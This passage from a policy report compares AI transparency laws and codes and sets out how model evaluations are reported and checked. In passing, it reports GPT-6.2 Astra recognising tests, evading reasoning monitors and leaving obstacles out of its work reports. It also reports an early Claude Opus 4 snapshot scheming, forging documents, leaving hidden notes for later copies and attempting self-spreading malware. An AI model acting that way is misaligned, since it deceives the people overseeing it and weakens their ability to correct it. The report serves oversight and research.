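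Even for the risks it covers, SB 53 gives the developer a lot of discretion. It sets no minimum length for a summary, and a company that used no outside evaluators can write that it used none. Neither list includes the model's general capabilities or limitations, which the White House commitments and the Hiroshima code both treat as central. Training data is also missing, although a separate California law requires generative AI developers to publish information about it.

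The main protection against an empty report is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban encourages developers to be accurate, but it may also encourage them to write less.

New York's law changes little in these lists. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three state laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audit. New York's stricter wording mostly concerns the safety framework, in which a large developer must describe its practices in more detail. This could indirectly improve the reports, because readers can compare what a company did for a model with a more precise account of what it had promised.

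Illinois has almost the same list, according to MeriTalk, but its law requires large developers to provide their summaries in machine-readable form. Wilson Sonsini notes that neither California nor New York requires this. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the purpose is to make developers' claims about their models easier to verify.

In a machine-readable file, each piece of information has a label that a program can find. A researcher could collect every developer's file and list in seconds which models had reached a biological threshold, or which results had changed since the previous release. With PDFs of a few hundred pages, someone has to find each figure and check what it means. But a machine-readable format can't make two companies' thresholds equivalent. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and Anthropic's threshold for known biological weapons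 come from different policies, so a table with both in one column could mislead. The common format that the Paris declaration promises would help more if it also included common definitions.

### The Hiroshima list and the EU Model Report

The Hiroshima code covers more subjects than the state laws but is much less firm. It calls for reports with details of evaluations for safety, security, societal and human rights risks; the model's capabilities and important limitations; the results of red-teaming; and the model's effects on society, including harmful bias, discrimination, threats to privacy and effects on fairness. The reports should also be clear enough for customers to interpret the model's output and use it properly.

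The list begins with "for example", so a company can follow the code and still leave some items out. Reports under the OECD's framework describe companies, so they do not fill the gaps for individual models.

The EU's Model Report has the most demanding list of required contents, set out in the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter*. The signatory first describes the model's design, training method and data, capabilities and tendencies, and how it differs from the company's other models. It explains how people use or will use the model, including to develop or oversee other models. It then sets out how the model should behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. It also supplies the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message.

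In the next part of the report, the signatory must justify proceeding by explaining why the risks are acceptable and what safety margin remains. It must also list foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and describe how it made the decision, including any outside input.

The signatory then presents the evidence, which includes the risk analysis, the results of all relevant evaluations, how they worked, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that the AI Office doesn't have to rely on the signatory's interpretation. The signatory also describes its safeguards and their limits, and attaches any available reports from outside evaluators or explains why it used none. It must also report developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow.

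Suppose testers get past a model's safeguards and obtain useful help with a biological weapon in 4 out of 100 attempts. Under SB 53, a large developer could summarise the test and report the 4% success rate. In a Model Report, it would also have to explain why 4% is acceptable. It might argue that each successful attempt took a specialist ten hours and that its monitoring usually closes such accounts within an hour. It would then have to say what would undermine this argument, perhaps a method that cuts the ten hours to thirty minutes. The AI Office could then dispute specific parts of the company's argument.

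The public may see very little of this. A signatory has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, the EU's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The signatory can remove sensitive material, and it doesn't have to publish a summary at all if its model is considered at least as safe as a suitable reference model. California requires a much shorter document, but the developer has to publish it.

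| Element | Hiroshima code | California and New York | Illinois (from January 2027) | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact route, release date, languages | Not listed | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | Mostly in separate technical documentation |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Yes | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | Yes, with topics to refuse |
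| General capabilities and limitations | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Risk assessments and results | Safety, security, society and human rights | Large developers; summary of catastrophic risks | Same, in machine-readable form | Full results for systemic risks |
| Red-teaming results | Yes | Only as part of the risk summary | Only as part of the risk summary | Yes, where relevant to systemic risk |
| Bias, privacy and fairness | Yes | No | No | Only if they amount to a systemic risk |
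| Safeguards | Not listed | Large developers, as steps under the framework | Large developers, as steps under the framework | Yes, with their limits |
| Part played by outside evaluators | Not listed | Large developers; extent only | Large developers; extent only | Their reports, or the reason for having none |
| Training method and data | Not listed | No | No | Yes |
| Reasons for release, and what would undermine them | No | No | No | Yes |
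| System prompt and sample answers | No | No | No | Yes |
| Update after new evidence | Yes, with no deadline | Only after a substantial modification | Only after a substantial modification | Yes, with a change log |
| Who reads it | The public | The public | The public | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary |

### What is missing from the lists

None of these instruments requires a developer to publish the model's training compute, even though the main legal thresholds depend on it. Developers object that the figure could help rivals work out how efficient their methods are. They could answer most of the legal question, and reveal much less, by stating only that the total was above 10^26 operations.

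The lists also omit the date staff began using the model, so a reader can't tell whether the company had two weeks of experience with it or six months. They don't include a plan for withdrawing the model either.

The public lists also don't require a developer to name the tests it has dropped since its last report. A developer may have a good reason to drop a test. OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) that it had retired two sets of prompt-injection tests, which measure whether a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. Recent models did so well on them that the scores no longer separated one model from another. But a company could also drop a test because its new model had done badly on it, and readers would notice only if they compared the two reports line by line.

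The developer's reasons for proceeding, which only the EU requires, are probably the most valuable of the items required by just one instrument. Without them, readers have to guess how the company went from a long list of scores to a decision to release. Outsiders can also learn which later news to watch for if they know the conditions that would undermine the decision. Some of this must stay confidential, since a precise account of what would defeat the safeguards would help an attacker. But a developer could publish the general argument and give the details only to the AI Office.

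Only the state laws list a contact route. It costs almost nothing and gives anyone who finds a dangerous flaw a place to report it.

### OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released its flagship GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for both models the same day. California's requirements for large developers almost certainly applied, although OpenAI's training compute is not public.

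The card is strongest on the assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI places both models at "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, and at the lower "High" level for biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to outsiders that reaches "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, while Sol does not reach that level. Readers can therefore see which thresholds each model crossed, which is the main purpose of SB 53's second list.

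The evidence behind these ratings is much more detailed than a summary. According to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the biology section covers pages 7 to 22 and includes several tests he had not seen before. In one, the model had to predict whether experiments would support certain hypotheses, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it had to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology.

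OpenAI also included unflattering results, which neither state list specifically requires. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They also became less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with admitting the self-improvement rating "rather than dodging". But he expects the company's monitoring of the model's reasoning to be of little value where it matters most, a criticism he could make because OpenAI had published the results.

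The card easily meets the state requirement on outside evaluators. It includes findings on misaligned behaviour from the UK's AI Security Institute and a simulated laboratory exercise by the firm Sequitur Research. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much detail a statement about the "extent" of outside involvement can leave out. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, got access on 26 October and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It tested several versions of the model, including one without the separate filters for biological misuse, which showed whether the model itself would refuse requests for help in evading screening. An early version rarely refused, but after SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

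A developer could comply with SB 53 by writing only that an outside group had tested the model's biological safeguards. Readers learn much more if the developer also reports that the group found a weakness, that one layer of protection failed while another held, and that the developer fixed the weakness before release.

The card gives less detail about internal use. Mowshowitz found little to report from its section on the subject except that staff had been using the models under controls similar to those for customers. OpenAI gave more detail in the earlier GPT-6 Astra card, where it described encrypted copies of the model, monitoring that can alert a person to stop a task, and an alignment test that the model must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access. Even that card did not give the date on which internal use began.

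Training data has also received less space over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, used four sentences to name the sources (the public internet, partners, users and paid trainers) and describe how the company filtered the data. The September card has one sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and a filter to reduce personal information. The GPT-6.2 card has a section under the same heading. The state laws require nothing about training data in these reports, so one such sentence would satisfy them, but it would not be enough for a Model Report.

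The items on California's first list fit awkwardly into a system card like this one, which opens with safety, training, internal use and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), gives the plainest statement of what the models are for, offering Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. SB 53 lets a developer put the required facts in a larger document such as a system card, but it is less clear whether a card, a launch page and a set of usage rules can together count as one report. Listing the seven basic facts in a box on the card's first page would remove that doubt.

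OpenAI gives only some of the reasons for proceeding that the EU Code asks for. In the passage with the ratings, it discusses the thresholds and then says it has applied its strongest safeguards yet, but it doesn't state how much risk it believes remains or what would change its decision. OpenAI signed the Code, so it should have given the AI Office its full reasoning in its Model Report.

The card would do worst against the Hiroshima list on effects on society. Mowshowitz's outline has no heading for bias, employment or energy use, although he skips the parts he finds unsurprising. The first nine chapters OpenAI lists for the GPT-6 Astra card have no such heading either, but they do cover health advice, mental health, false statements and protections for users under 18. OpenAI therefore reports on far more than catastrophes, but it chooses which everyday harms to include.

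### Before, with or after the release

The state laws require a developer to publish the report before or when it deploys the model. OpenAI and Anthropic met this deadline for GPT-6.2 and Opus 5.5 by publishing on the day of release. Customers therefore had the information when they first used the model, but outsiders had no chance to respond before the release. A week's notice would have given them that chance, but competitors would also have learned about the product and, for a model with Astra's hacking skills, attackers would have learned what was coming.

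The EU deadline is similar but more flexible. A signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. If the office believes that the company is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, provided that the company immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any wider changes in risk. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 exactly 15 business days after Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, so with the longest permitted delay, the full report on those two models would have been due on the day their successor came out.

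Outside evaluators often publish later than the developer. SecureBio delivered its final report to OpenAI four days before the release of GPT-6.2 and published its account on 2 December, 15 days after the release. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out on 1 December, when GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for 89 days. The institute had tested both models, with their cyber safeguards off, on a simulated company network with no deliberately added weaknesses, and both solved it. A report that is complete on release day can therefore still lack important evidence, so the duty to update it is important.

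The state laws only weakly require developers to update their reports. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified model, but not when new evidence emerges about an unchanged one. When Anthropic raised its estimate of its existing models' alignment risk in August 2026, SB 53 would not have required it to revise the older system cards. The ban on misleading statements probably doesn't require an update either, since a statement that was reasonable when published doesn't clearly become unlawful when later evidence contradicts it.

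The Hiroshima code calls on companies to keep their reports up to date but sets no deadline. Under the EU Code, a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. It must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of completing it, with a change log that explains what changed and why. A revised risk estimate like Anthropic's should prompt such an update, at least if it affects the original justification.

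OpenAI already keeps a public change log for some cards. Six days after it published the GPT-6 Astra card, it expanded the discussion of what its alignment tests could not establish and removed a chart it thought confusing. On 22 September it corrected the model's scores on a health test, which it had run with the wrong settings. The wrong scores had been public for 19 days. The log entry gives the reason for the correction but not the old scores, so a reader can't tell from it whether the error was trivial. Listing the old scores beside the new ones would add one line to the entry.

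The same log shows that on 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to an old card about "dots", always-on agents built on GPT-6 Astra. This is useful because laws based on compute can easily miss new tools built on an existing model. But OpenAI has not always used the same form. It covered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna first in an appendix to the Astra card and then in a separate update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on 7 October. Anyone who wants the current facts about GPT-6 Sol has to know about both the appendix and the update. GPT-6.1 Terra got its own document on 26 October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A single page for each model, with the latest report and links to older versions, would be easier to use.

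### Which harms belong in the report

US state laws limit the mandatory risk summaries to catastrophic risks, while the Hiroshima code includes bias, privacy and human rights. The EU Code falls between the two. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider whether the model poses other systemic risks, for example to fundamental rights or the environment, but many ordinary harms will be too small to count as systemic.

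The case for a narrow report is partly political. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" and much narrower than the vetoed SB 1047. Legislators who had just lost a broader fight had good reason to choose dangers that few people would defend. A broader report might also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and extremism, finding that they probably violated the companies' freedom of speech. A developer could more easily make the same objection to a required opinion on fairness than to a required test result on biological weapons.

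Supporters of a narrow report also argue that many everyday harms depend on how a customer uses the model. If a bank uses a chatbot to rank job applicants, the bank chooses the instructions and the data, and discrimination law already applies to the bank. The model's developer may not know that the ranking tool exists. They add that every extra subject makes a report longer, so readers could miss a warning about weapons.

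The narrow approach leaves out the harms that people are most likely to encounter, though the arguments for it are reasonable. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI ran its new model on samples of real past conversations to forecast how it would behave after release. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 responses, or about 86,000 per billion, would break its harassment policy before the product's other safeguards acted. It also forecast that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% of responses with GPT-5.5 to 0.07%, a 40% increase. No state law required OpenAI to publish either figure, and a rival could withhold a worse one and still comply fully with SB 53.

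Advocates of broader reports add that the topics a law requires reports to cover influence where companies put their effort. If a developer has to report on pathogens but not on whether its model treats people differently because of their names, the bias test is easier to cut when a release is late. The original model cards were meant to prevent this kind of neglect.

A release report suits some harms much better than others, so considering each harm separately eases much of the disagreement. Developers can test a model for bias and leaks of personal data before release, at modest cost, and the results are specific to that model. A short section with a few agreed measurements would be reasonable, even though it could not predict what every customer will do. By release day, the developer also knows, or can estimate, the total energy used in training. The EU already requires developers to record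 this figure in technical documentation for the authorities, so publishing it would take little extra work.

None of the instruments includes effects on employment in its list of contents, and a developer can't measure them on release day because they depend on what thousands of employers do over the following years. They also come more from all of a company's products, and its competitors' products, than from an update like the one from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2. A guess about jobs in every system card would add pages but little information. A yearly company report with figures on which tasks customers hand over to its models, and how that is changing, would be useful to economists.

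## How test results must be described so that others can check them

A developer can include every item the law requires and still describe its tests too briefly for anyone to check the results. Suppose a system card has only one sentence about a biological test: "The model stayed below our threshold." This may well be true, but readers can't tell what the model had to do, how often it tried, how close it came, or whether the company chose the threshold after seeing the score. An outside laboratory would not have enough information to repeat the test.

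To check such a claim, readers need to know at least:

- which version of the model the developer tested, and which safeguards were on
- which tasks it used, how many there were and how it graded the answers
- how many attempts the model had at each task, and whether the score is the average or the best of them
- what tools, instructions and time the model had
- how well people with a stated level of expertise did on the same tasks
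- how uncertain the score is
- what score would have changed the developer's conclusion, and when the developer decided on that score

A description that others can check can be short. For example, a developer could report that it gave the final model, without safeguards, one attempt at each of 50 laboratory problems, with web access and an hour per problem. It could add that the model solved 15, while ten virologists working under the same conditions solved 27 on average, and that the company had decided before the test to add safeguards if the model's success rate reached 40%. These details would be enough for readers to see that the original claim was too strong.

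### What a score of 15 out of 50 shows

The model solved 30% of the tasks, which is below the 40% threshold. But the 50 tasks are only a sample of the problems someone might bring to the model, and it might have done better on another 50. A standard 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) puts the underlying success rate between about 19% and 44%. If the developer repeated the test with many fresh sets of tasks, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Since 40% lies inside the interval, the developer can't conclude from this test that the model is below the threshold, or that it is above it.

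A larger test could settle the matter. If the model solved 60 of 200 tasks, its score would still be 30%, but the interval would run from 24% to 37%, entirely below the threshold. With only 50 tasks, the model would have to solve 13 or fewer for the interval to stay below the threshold. A developer can do this arithmetic before running the test to find out whether 50 tasks are enough for the claim it hopes to make.

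Running the same 50 tasks ten times would reduce the random variation in the model's answers, but not the variation from the choice of tasks. A developer that reports an uncertainty interval should therefore state which of these sources of variation it covers.

The decision rule also affects how much effort the developer puts into the test. If only the score has to be below the threshold, a dangerous model has a fair chance of passing a small test by luck. Requiring the top of the interval to be below the threshold gives the developer a reason to add tasks, because a smaller test produces a wider interval and is therefore harder to pass.

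The number of attempts can matter even more than the number of tasks. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and about a 92% chance in 50. A developer could accurately report either 5% or 40% for the same model, so readers need to know the number of attempts to compare the figures.

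An average score of 5% could also mean either that the model has a 5% chance of solving each task, or that it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others. In the second case, allowing ten attempts at each task would not raise the score. Reporting the share of tasks that the model solved at least once would help readers distinguish these cases.

Whether the single-attempt score or the best-of-several score is closer to the real danger depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Someone writing attack software can run ten versions and see at once which one works. A novice with ten different protocols for growing a virus can't tell which is right without weeks of laboratory work, so the single-attempt score may be more realistic for the novice. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, expect the average and the maximum to be the most informative scores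 in most cases. In their invented example of good reporting, a model scores 47.3% on average in ordinary conditions, and 63.7% when the testers give it better supporting software and more time, then keep the best of five answers.

### Thresholds chosen in advance

A developer that chooses its threshold after a test can choose one that the model passes. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting language models used in high-stakes work, openly reports a trial in which the developers set no minimum scores in advance. The report-writing system they tested scored 0.92 on average. With a minimum of 0.80 in every category, it would have failed in two, comparing methods and describing limitations. The average hid both failures, and a developer that wanted to release the system could have chosen a lower minimum that it passed.

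A threshold also needs an explanation, because a test can be better at showing that a model lacks an ability than at showing that it has one. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60%. Answering such questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill. But a score above 60% is only weak evidence of that skill, and the developer would need to run harder tests. If a card gives the threshold without this reasoning, readers may think that scores above and below it are equally informative.

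### Three proposed standards

McCaslin and colleagues propose STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), which they developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version covers only question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. It has 28 criteria, but normally no more than 23 apply because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets fully and half a point for each it meets partly.

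Some of STREAM's criteria go beyond the test itself. A developer should report how long its staff had to consider the results before release, whether they disagreed about them, and how much better the model might do within three to six months as people learn to use it. This information must be in the report, since readers may not find a figure that appears only in the original paper on the benchmark. STREAM measures only how well a developer describes its tests, so a thorough account of a bad test could get full marks, though readers could then see that the test was bad.

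*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and presents a broader approach, a short card for any general-purpose model. The card lists the languages and types of input that the developer tested, and matches each claimed ability to a benchmark, a scoring method and a way of prompting the model. The developer should also name a team that answers challenges to its claims and publish deadlines for its responses, which STREAM does not require. But the card's main table has no column for the number of tasks, the uncertainty or a threshold, so a result of 15 out of 50 would appear only as 30.0.

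*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is a separate project, despite its similar name. It argues that researchers rarely adopt forms they must fill in by hand, so its software gathers published results and flags what is missing. The software also traces each score to the exact part of the benchmark it came from. For instance, GPT-5's score of 99.4% "on MATH" comes from one section of a smaller version of that benchmark, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

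| | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
| Tests covered | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Capability and safety tests of general-purpose models | Published benchmark results of any kind |
| Who supplies the information | The developer | The developer | Mostly software, from public sources |
| What it adds | Uncertainty, human comparison, thresholds and reasoning | Languages tested, and a way to challenge a claim | Comparison of results from different organisations |
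| Main gap | Trials with people, red-teaming and other risks | Number of tasks, uncertainty and thresholds | Details that the sources don't record |
| First sample | 3 reports | 3 models | About 102,000 results for 5,816 models |

STREAM is the most useful of the three for the dangerous-capability tests in a system card because it alone focuses on whether a result supports a claim about risk. Its criteria would need adapting for cybersecurity or trials with people, though STREAM says that extending it to other risks would be fairly simple.

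### How published reports fared

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately before all three discussed the scores and sent them to the companies for comment.

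Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully explaining how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. But developers described individual tests much less completely. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one of o3's tests and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-described test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

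Three cases show how much these omissions can matter. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how good the model was. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version, so the comparison isn't exact.)

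OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 had both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. In the version OpenAI used, the model had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the version it recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI didn't ignore it, but the case shows why a developer needs to describe a test's format and how it might affect the scores.

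Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons and published none of them, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. The test was also so small that a score near 50% would have a 95% confidence interval extending about 16 percentage points in each direction.

The cards that Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in had even larger gaps, although two of their three models were small, so their results are weak evidence about frontier models. For Gemini Flash 2.0, they found 13 benchmark scores but could not establish the scoring method for any of them. Google mentioned a safety review in its announcement but gave no findings. Alibaba said in its announcement that Qwen3-4B-Base was trained in 119 languages, but the cited benchmarks covered 63, and the researchers found no safety results. OLMo 2, an open research model, had a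 safety score of 80.6, averaged over six datasets. Five scores of 90 and one of 34 would give almost the same average, so a serious weakness could have gone unnoticed.

Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results in their database lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Results for models working as agents never included the evaluation's plan or limits. They also compared 180 cases in which the developer and an outsider had both tested the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

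The database probably makes reporting look worse than it is. The software finds only what its sources record, so it can miss a setting that appears in a long system card. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the database, which must lower that figure. The numbers measure what people can learn from public collections of scores more reliably than they measure what developers disclose.

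They also found that only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since solving three more tasks on a 50-task test raises the score by six percentage points. But readers usually see only one figure, so they can't tell whether another tester would have got a similar one.

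It is unclear whether reports are improving. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites analyses that found declining quality. Both could be right if the best reports are getting longer while other companies publish less.

### Selective reporting

A developer can describe every published test perfectly and still mislead readers by leaving out other tests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) concedes that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively. It also warns of "safetywashing", in which a company appears safe by reporting measures that have little to do with actual safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a report may omit both awkward results and attacks that the company never tried.

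Suppose a model's true success rate is 40%, and the developer tests it on five different sets of 50 tasks. The scores will vary by chance, and if the developer publishes only the lowest, that score will be about 32% on average, which looks well below a 40% threshold. The published test could meet every STREAM criterion for size, format and uncertainty, and the reader would still get a false impression. The developer can prevent this only by reporting all five scores.

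A developer's incentives also depend on the type of test. Developers want high scores on programming benchmarks, so they have a reason to give the model good tools and many attempts. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score is more convenient, and allowing only one attempt with few tools helps produce one. Readers can check for this by comparing the test conditions in the launch announcement with those in the safety tests. If the model had an hour and a web browser for the tests in the announcement but neither for the safety tests, the developer should explain why.

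Results from an earlier checkpoint can understate what the released model can do. STREAM lets developers use such results if they identify the version tested and estimate how much the final model differs. A product name is not enough to identify the version, since a company can change the weights, filters, tools or standing instructions without changing the name. Developers should also state whether safeguards were on, since refusals can hide a model's abilities. But testing only a version without safeguards isn't always the cautious choice. According to McCaslin and colleagues, o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with safeguards than without them.

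Changing tests between releases can make results hard to compare, even when the change is justified. If the old model scored 60% on the old questions and the new model scores 55% on harder ones, readers can't tell whether the danger has gone up or down. The developer could solve this by running the old model on the new questions too. OpenAI explained a change clearly in the o3 report, when it replaced the multiple-choice answers in one laboratory test with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic.

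The most thorough protection is to register the list of tests, the versions and the thresholds with an outside body before testing starts. Readers could then compare the plan with the report and see what was left out. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends registering the plans for attacks and defences, keeping the results of tests that found nothing, and publishing a dated list of exactly what the developer tested. A fixed plan can hinder testers who discover something unexpected, so developers should be free to depart from it if they say so. In Ghosh and colleagues' database, no record linked to a registered plan.

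### What a developer may withhold

A report can contain too much detail. The exact wording of an attack that defeats a model's safeguards could help a criminal, as could a list of the laboratory steps on which the model gives good advice. Developers also have commercial reasons to protect their training and testing methods, and security reasons not to describe how they guard the weights. Private test questions lose much of their value if later models train on them.

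Most of these concerns justify removing only part of a description. McCaslin and colleagues print an invented example question with the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps blacked out. Readers can still see that the model had to write a detailed protocol, what the protocol had to cover, and that the question was about average in difficulty for the test. OpenAI published real examples with similar redactions in 2024.

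State law gives developers broad discretion over what to redact. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted information for five years. It doesn't have to send the full version to anyone, although a regulator could presumably ask for it in a dispute.

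A larger weakness is that SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments. A developer must explain why it redacted the number of tasks, but it can leave that number out of a summary without explanation.

Martinez (2025) notes that the permission to redact covers only published documents, while developers often use other companies' material under confidentiality agreements. A developer may therefore be unsure how to satisfy both the law and its contracts. It could avoid part of the problem by negotiating contracts with evaluators that always let it disclose the number of tasks, the conditions and the results.

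The Senate's text of Illinois's SB 315, published by the Illinois General Assembly, has nearly the same rule on redactions, but also gives the annual auditor access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid copies or notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. The state agency and the attorney general can get the report on request, but their copy may also be redacted. The auditor could therefore be the only outsider who sees everything unredacted. The audits do not start until 2028.

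STREAM offers a quicker version of this compromise. A developer can leave sensitive details out of the public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. Readers then have some assurance on the day of release, instead of waiting for a yearly audit. The statement has to be specific to be useful. A statement that the institute had read the prompts and thought they brought out the model's full ability would support a particular result, but "The institute reviewed our testing" is too vague to do so. The EU's confidential Model Report similarly separates public readers from those who receive the sensitive details.

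The argument that detail helps attackers is strong for the content of tests but weak for most of the numbers. Knowing that a developer used 50 tasks, allowed one attempt at each and set a threshold of 40% doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Security concerns also can't explain most of the gaps that Ghosh and colleagues found, because their database includes many ordinary tests of subjects such as mathematics and programming. Habit and convenience seem likelier explanations. Relying on a company's own judgement about what to hide is also risky. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

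The hardest thing to describe is how the testers drew out the model's abilities. Their prompts and techniques can be commercially valuable and useful to attackers, but without them readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model is weak or that the testers made little effort. An outside body's statement is most valuable here. The developer can also disclose the amount of effort without revealing the methods. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a company reports that its staff spent 240 hours over six weeks developing ways around the safeguards, and another 12 hours on a test in which the model had often refused to answer. Those figures would help readers judge the result and would be almost useless to attackers.

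## Who checks the tests and the reports

Even when a developer describes a test fully, readers usually have to trust that it ran the test as described. Outsiders can check its work in three ways. A third-party evaluator tests the model again. A reviewer judges whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. An auditor checks whether the developer did what the law or its own safety framework requires.

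Suppose a developer concludes that its new model can't give a novice serious help with a pathogen. An evaluator could give the model a fresh set of laboratory problems. A reviewer could ask whether 50 problems and a 40% threshold justify such a broad conclusion. An auditor could check dated records to see whether staff ran the tests before the release, as the company had promised, and whether the person who approved the release had the authority.

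A release can pass any one of these checks and fail another. An auditor will find nothing wrong with a company that follows a weak framework to the letter, even if the model is dangerous. If the company skips half the tests it promised, it should fail the audit even if the model is harmless.

| | Testing the model again | Reviewing the reasoning | Auditing compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and government institutes | METR and other invited experts; the EU AI Office | Private auditors, under Illinois law from 2028 |
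| Typical access | The model, sometimes without safeguards, for days or weeks | Risk reports, sometimes with confidential parts, and answers from staff | Internal records and unredacted documents |
| Who pays | Donors, taxpayers or the developer | Mostly donors or taxpayers | The developer |
| Who sees the result | The developer first, then often the public | The developer or the AI Office, sometimes the public | The developer, then the state and the public with redactions |

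### Evaluators and reviewers outside the company

METR mostly measures the length and difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by itself. Apollo Research, a London organisation, looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal its developer did not intend. Neither has a legal right to access a model, so the developer decides what they get, when and for how long.

In a rare public disagreement in 2025, Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, either inside the company or outside, because it schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. In some runs the snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading malware. Anthropic included the advice in its system card that May. It attributed much of the behaviour to a tendency to follow harmful instructions too readily, which it had since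 largely fixed, and it released a later version of the model.

The early access was useful because Anthropic could still change the model. But Apollo's finding applied only to the snapshot, so readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own tests for evidence that the fix worked. They also knew about Apollo's advice only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

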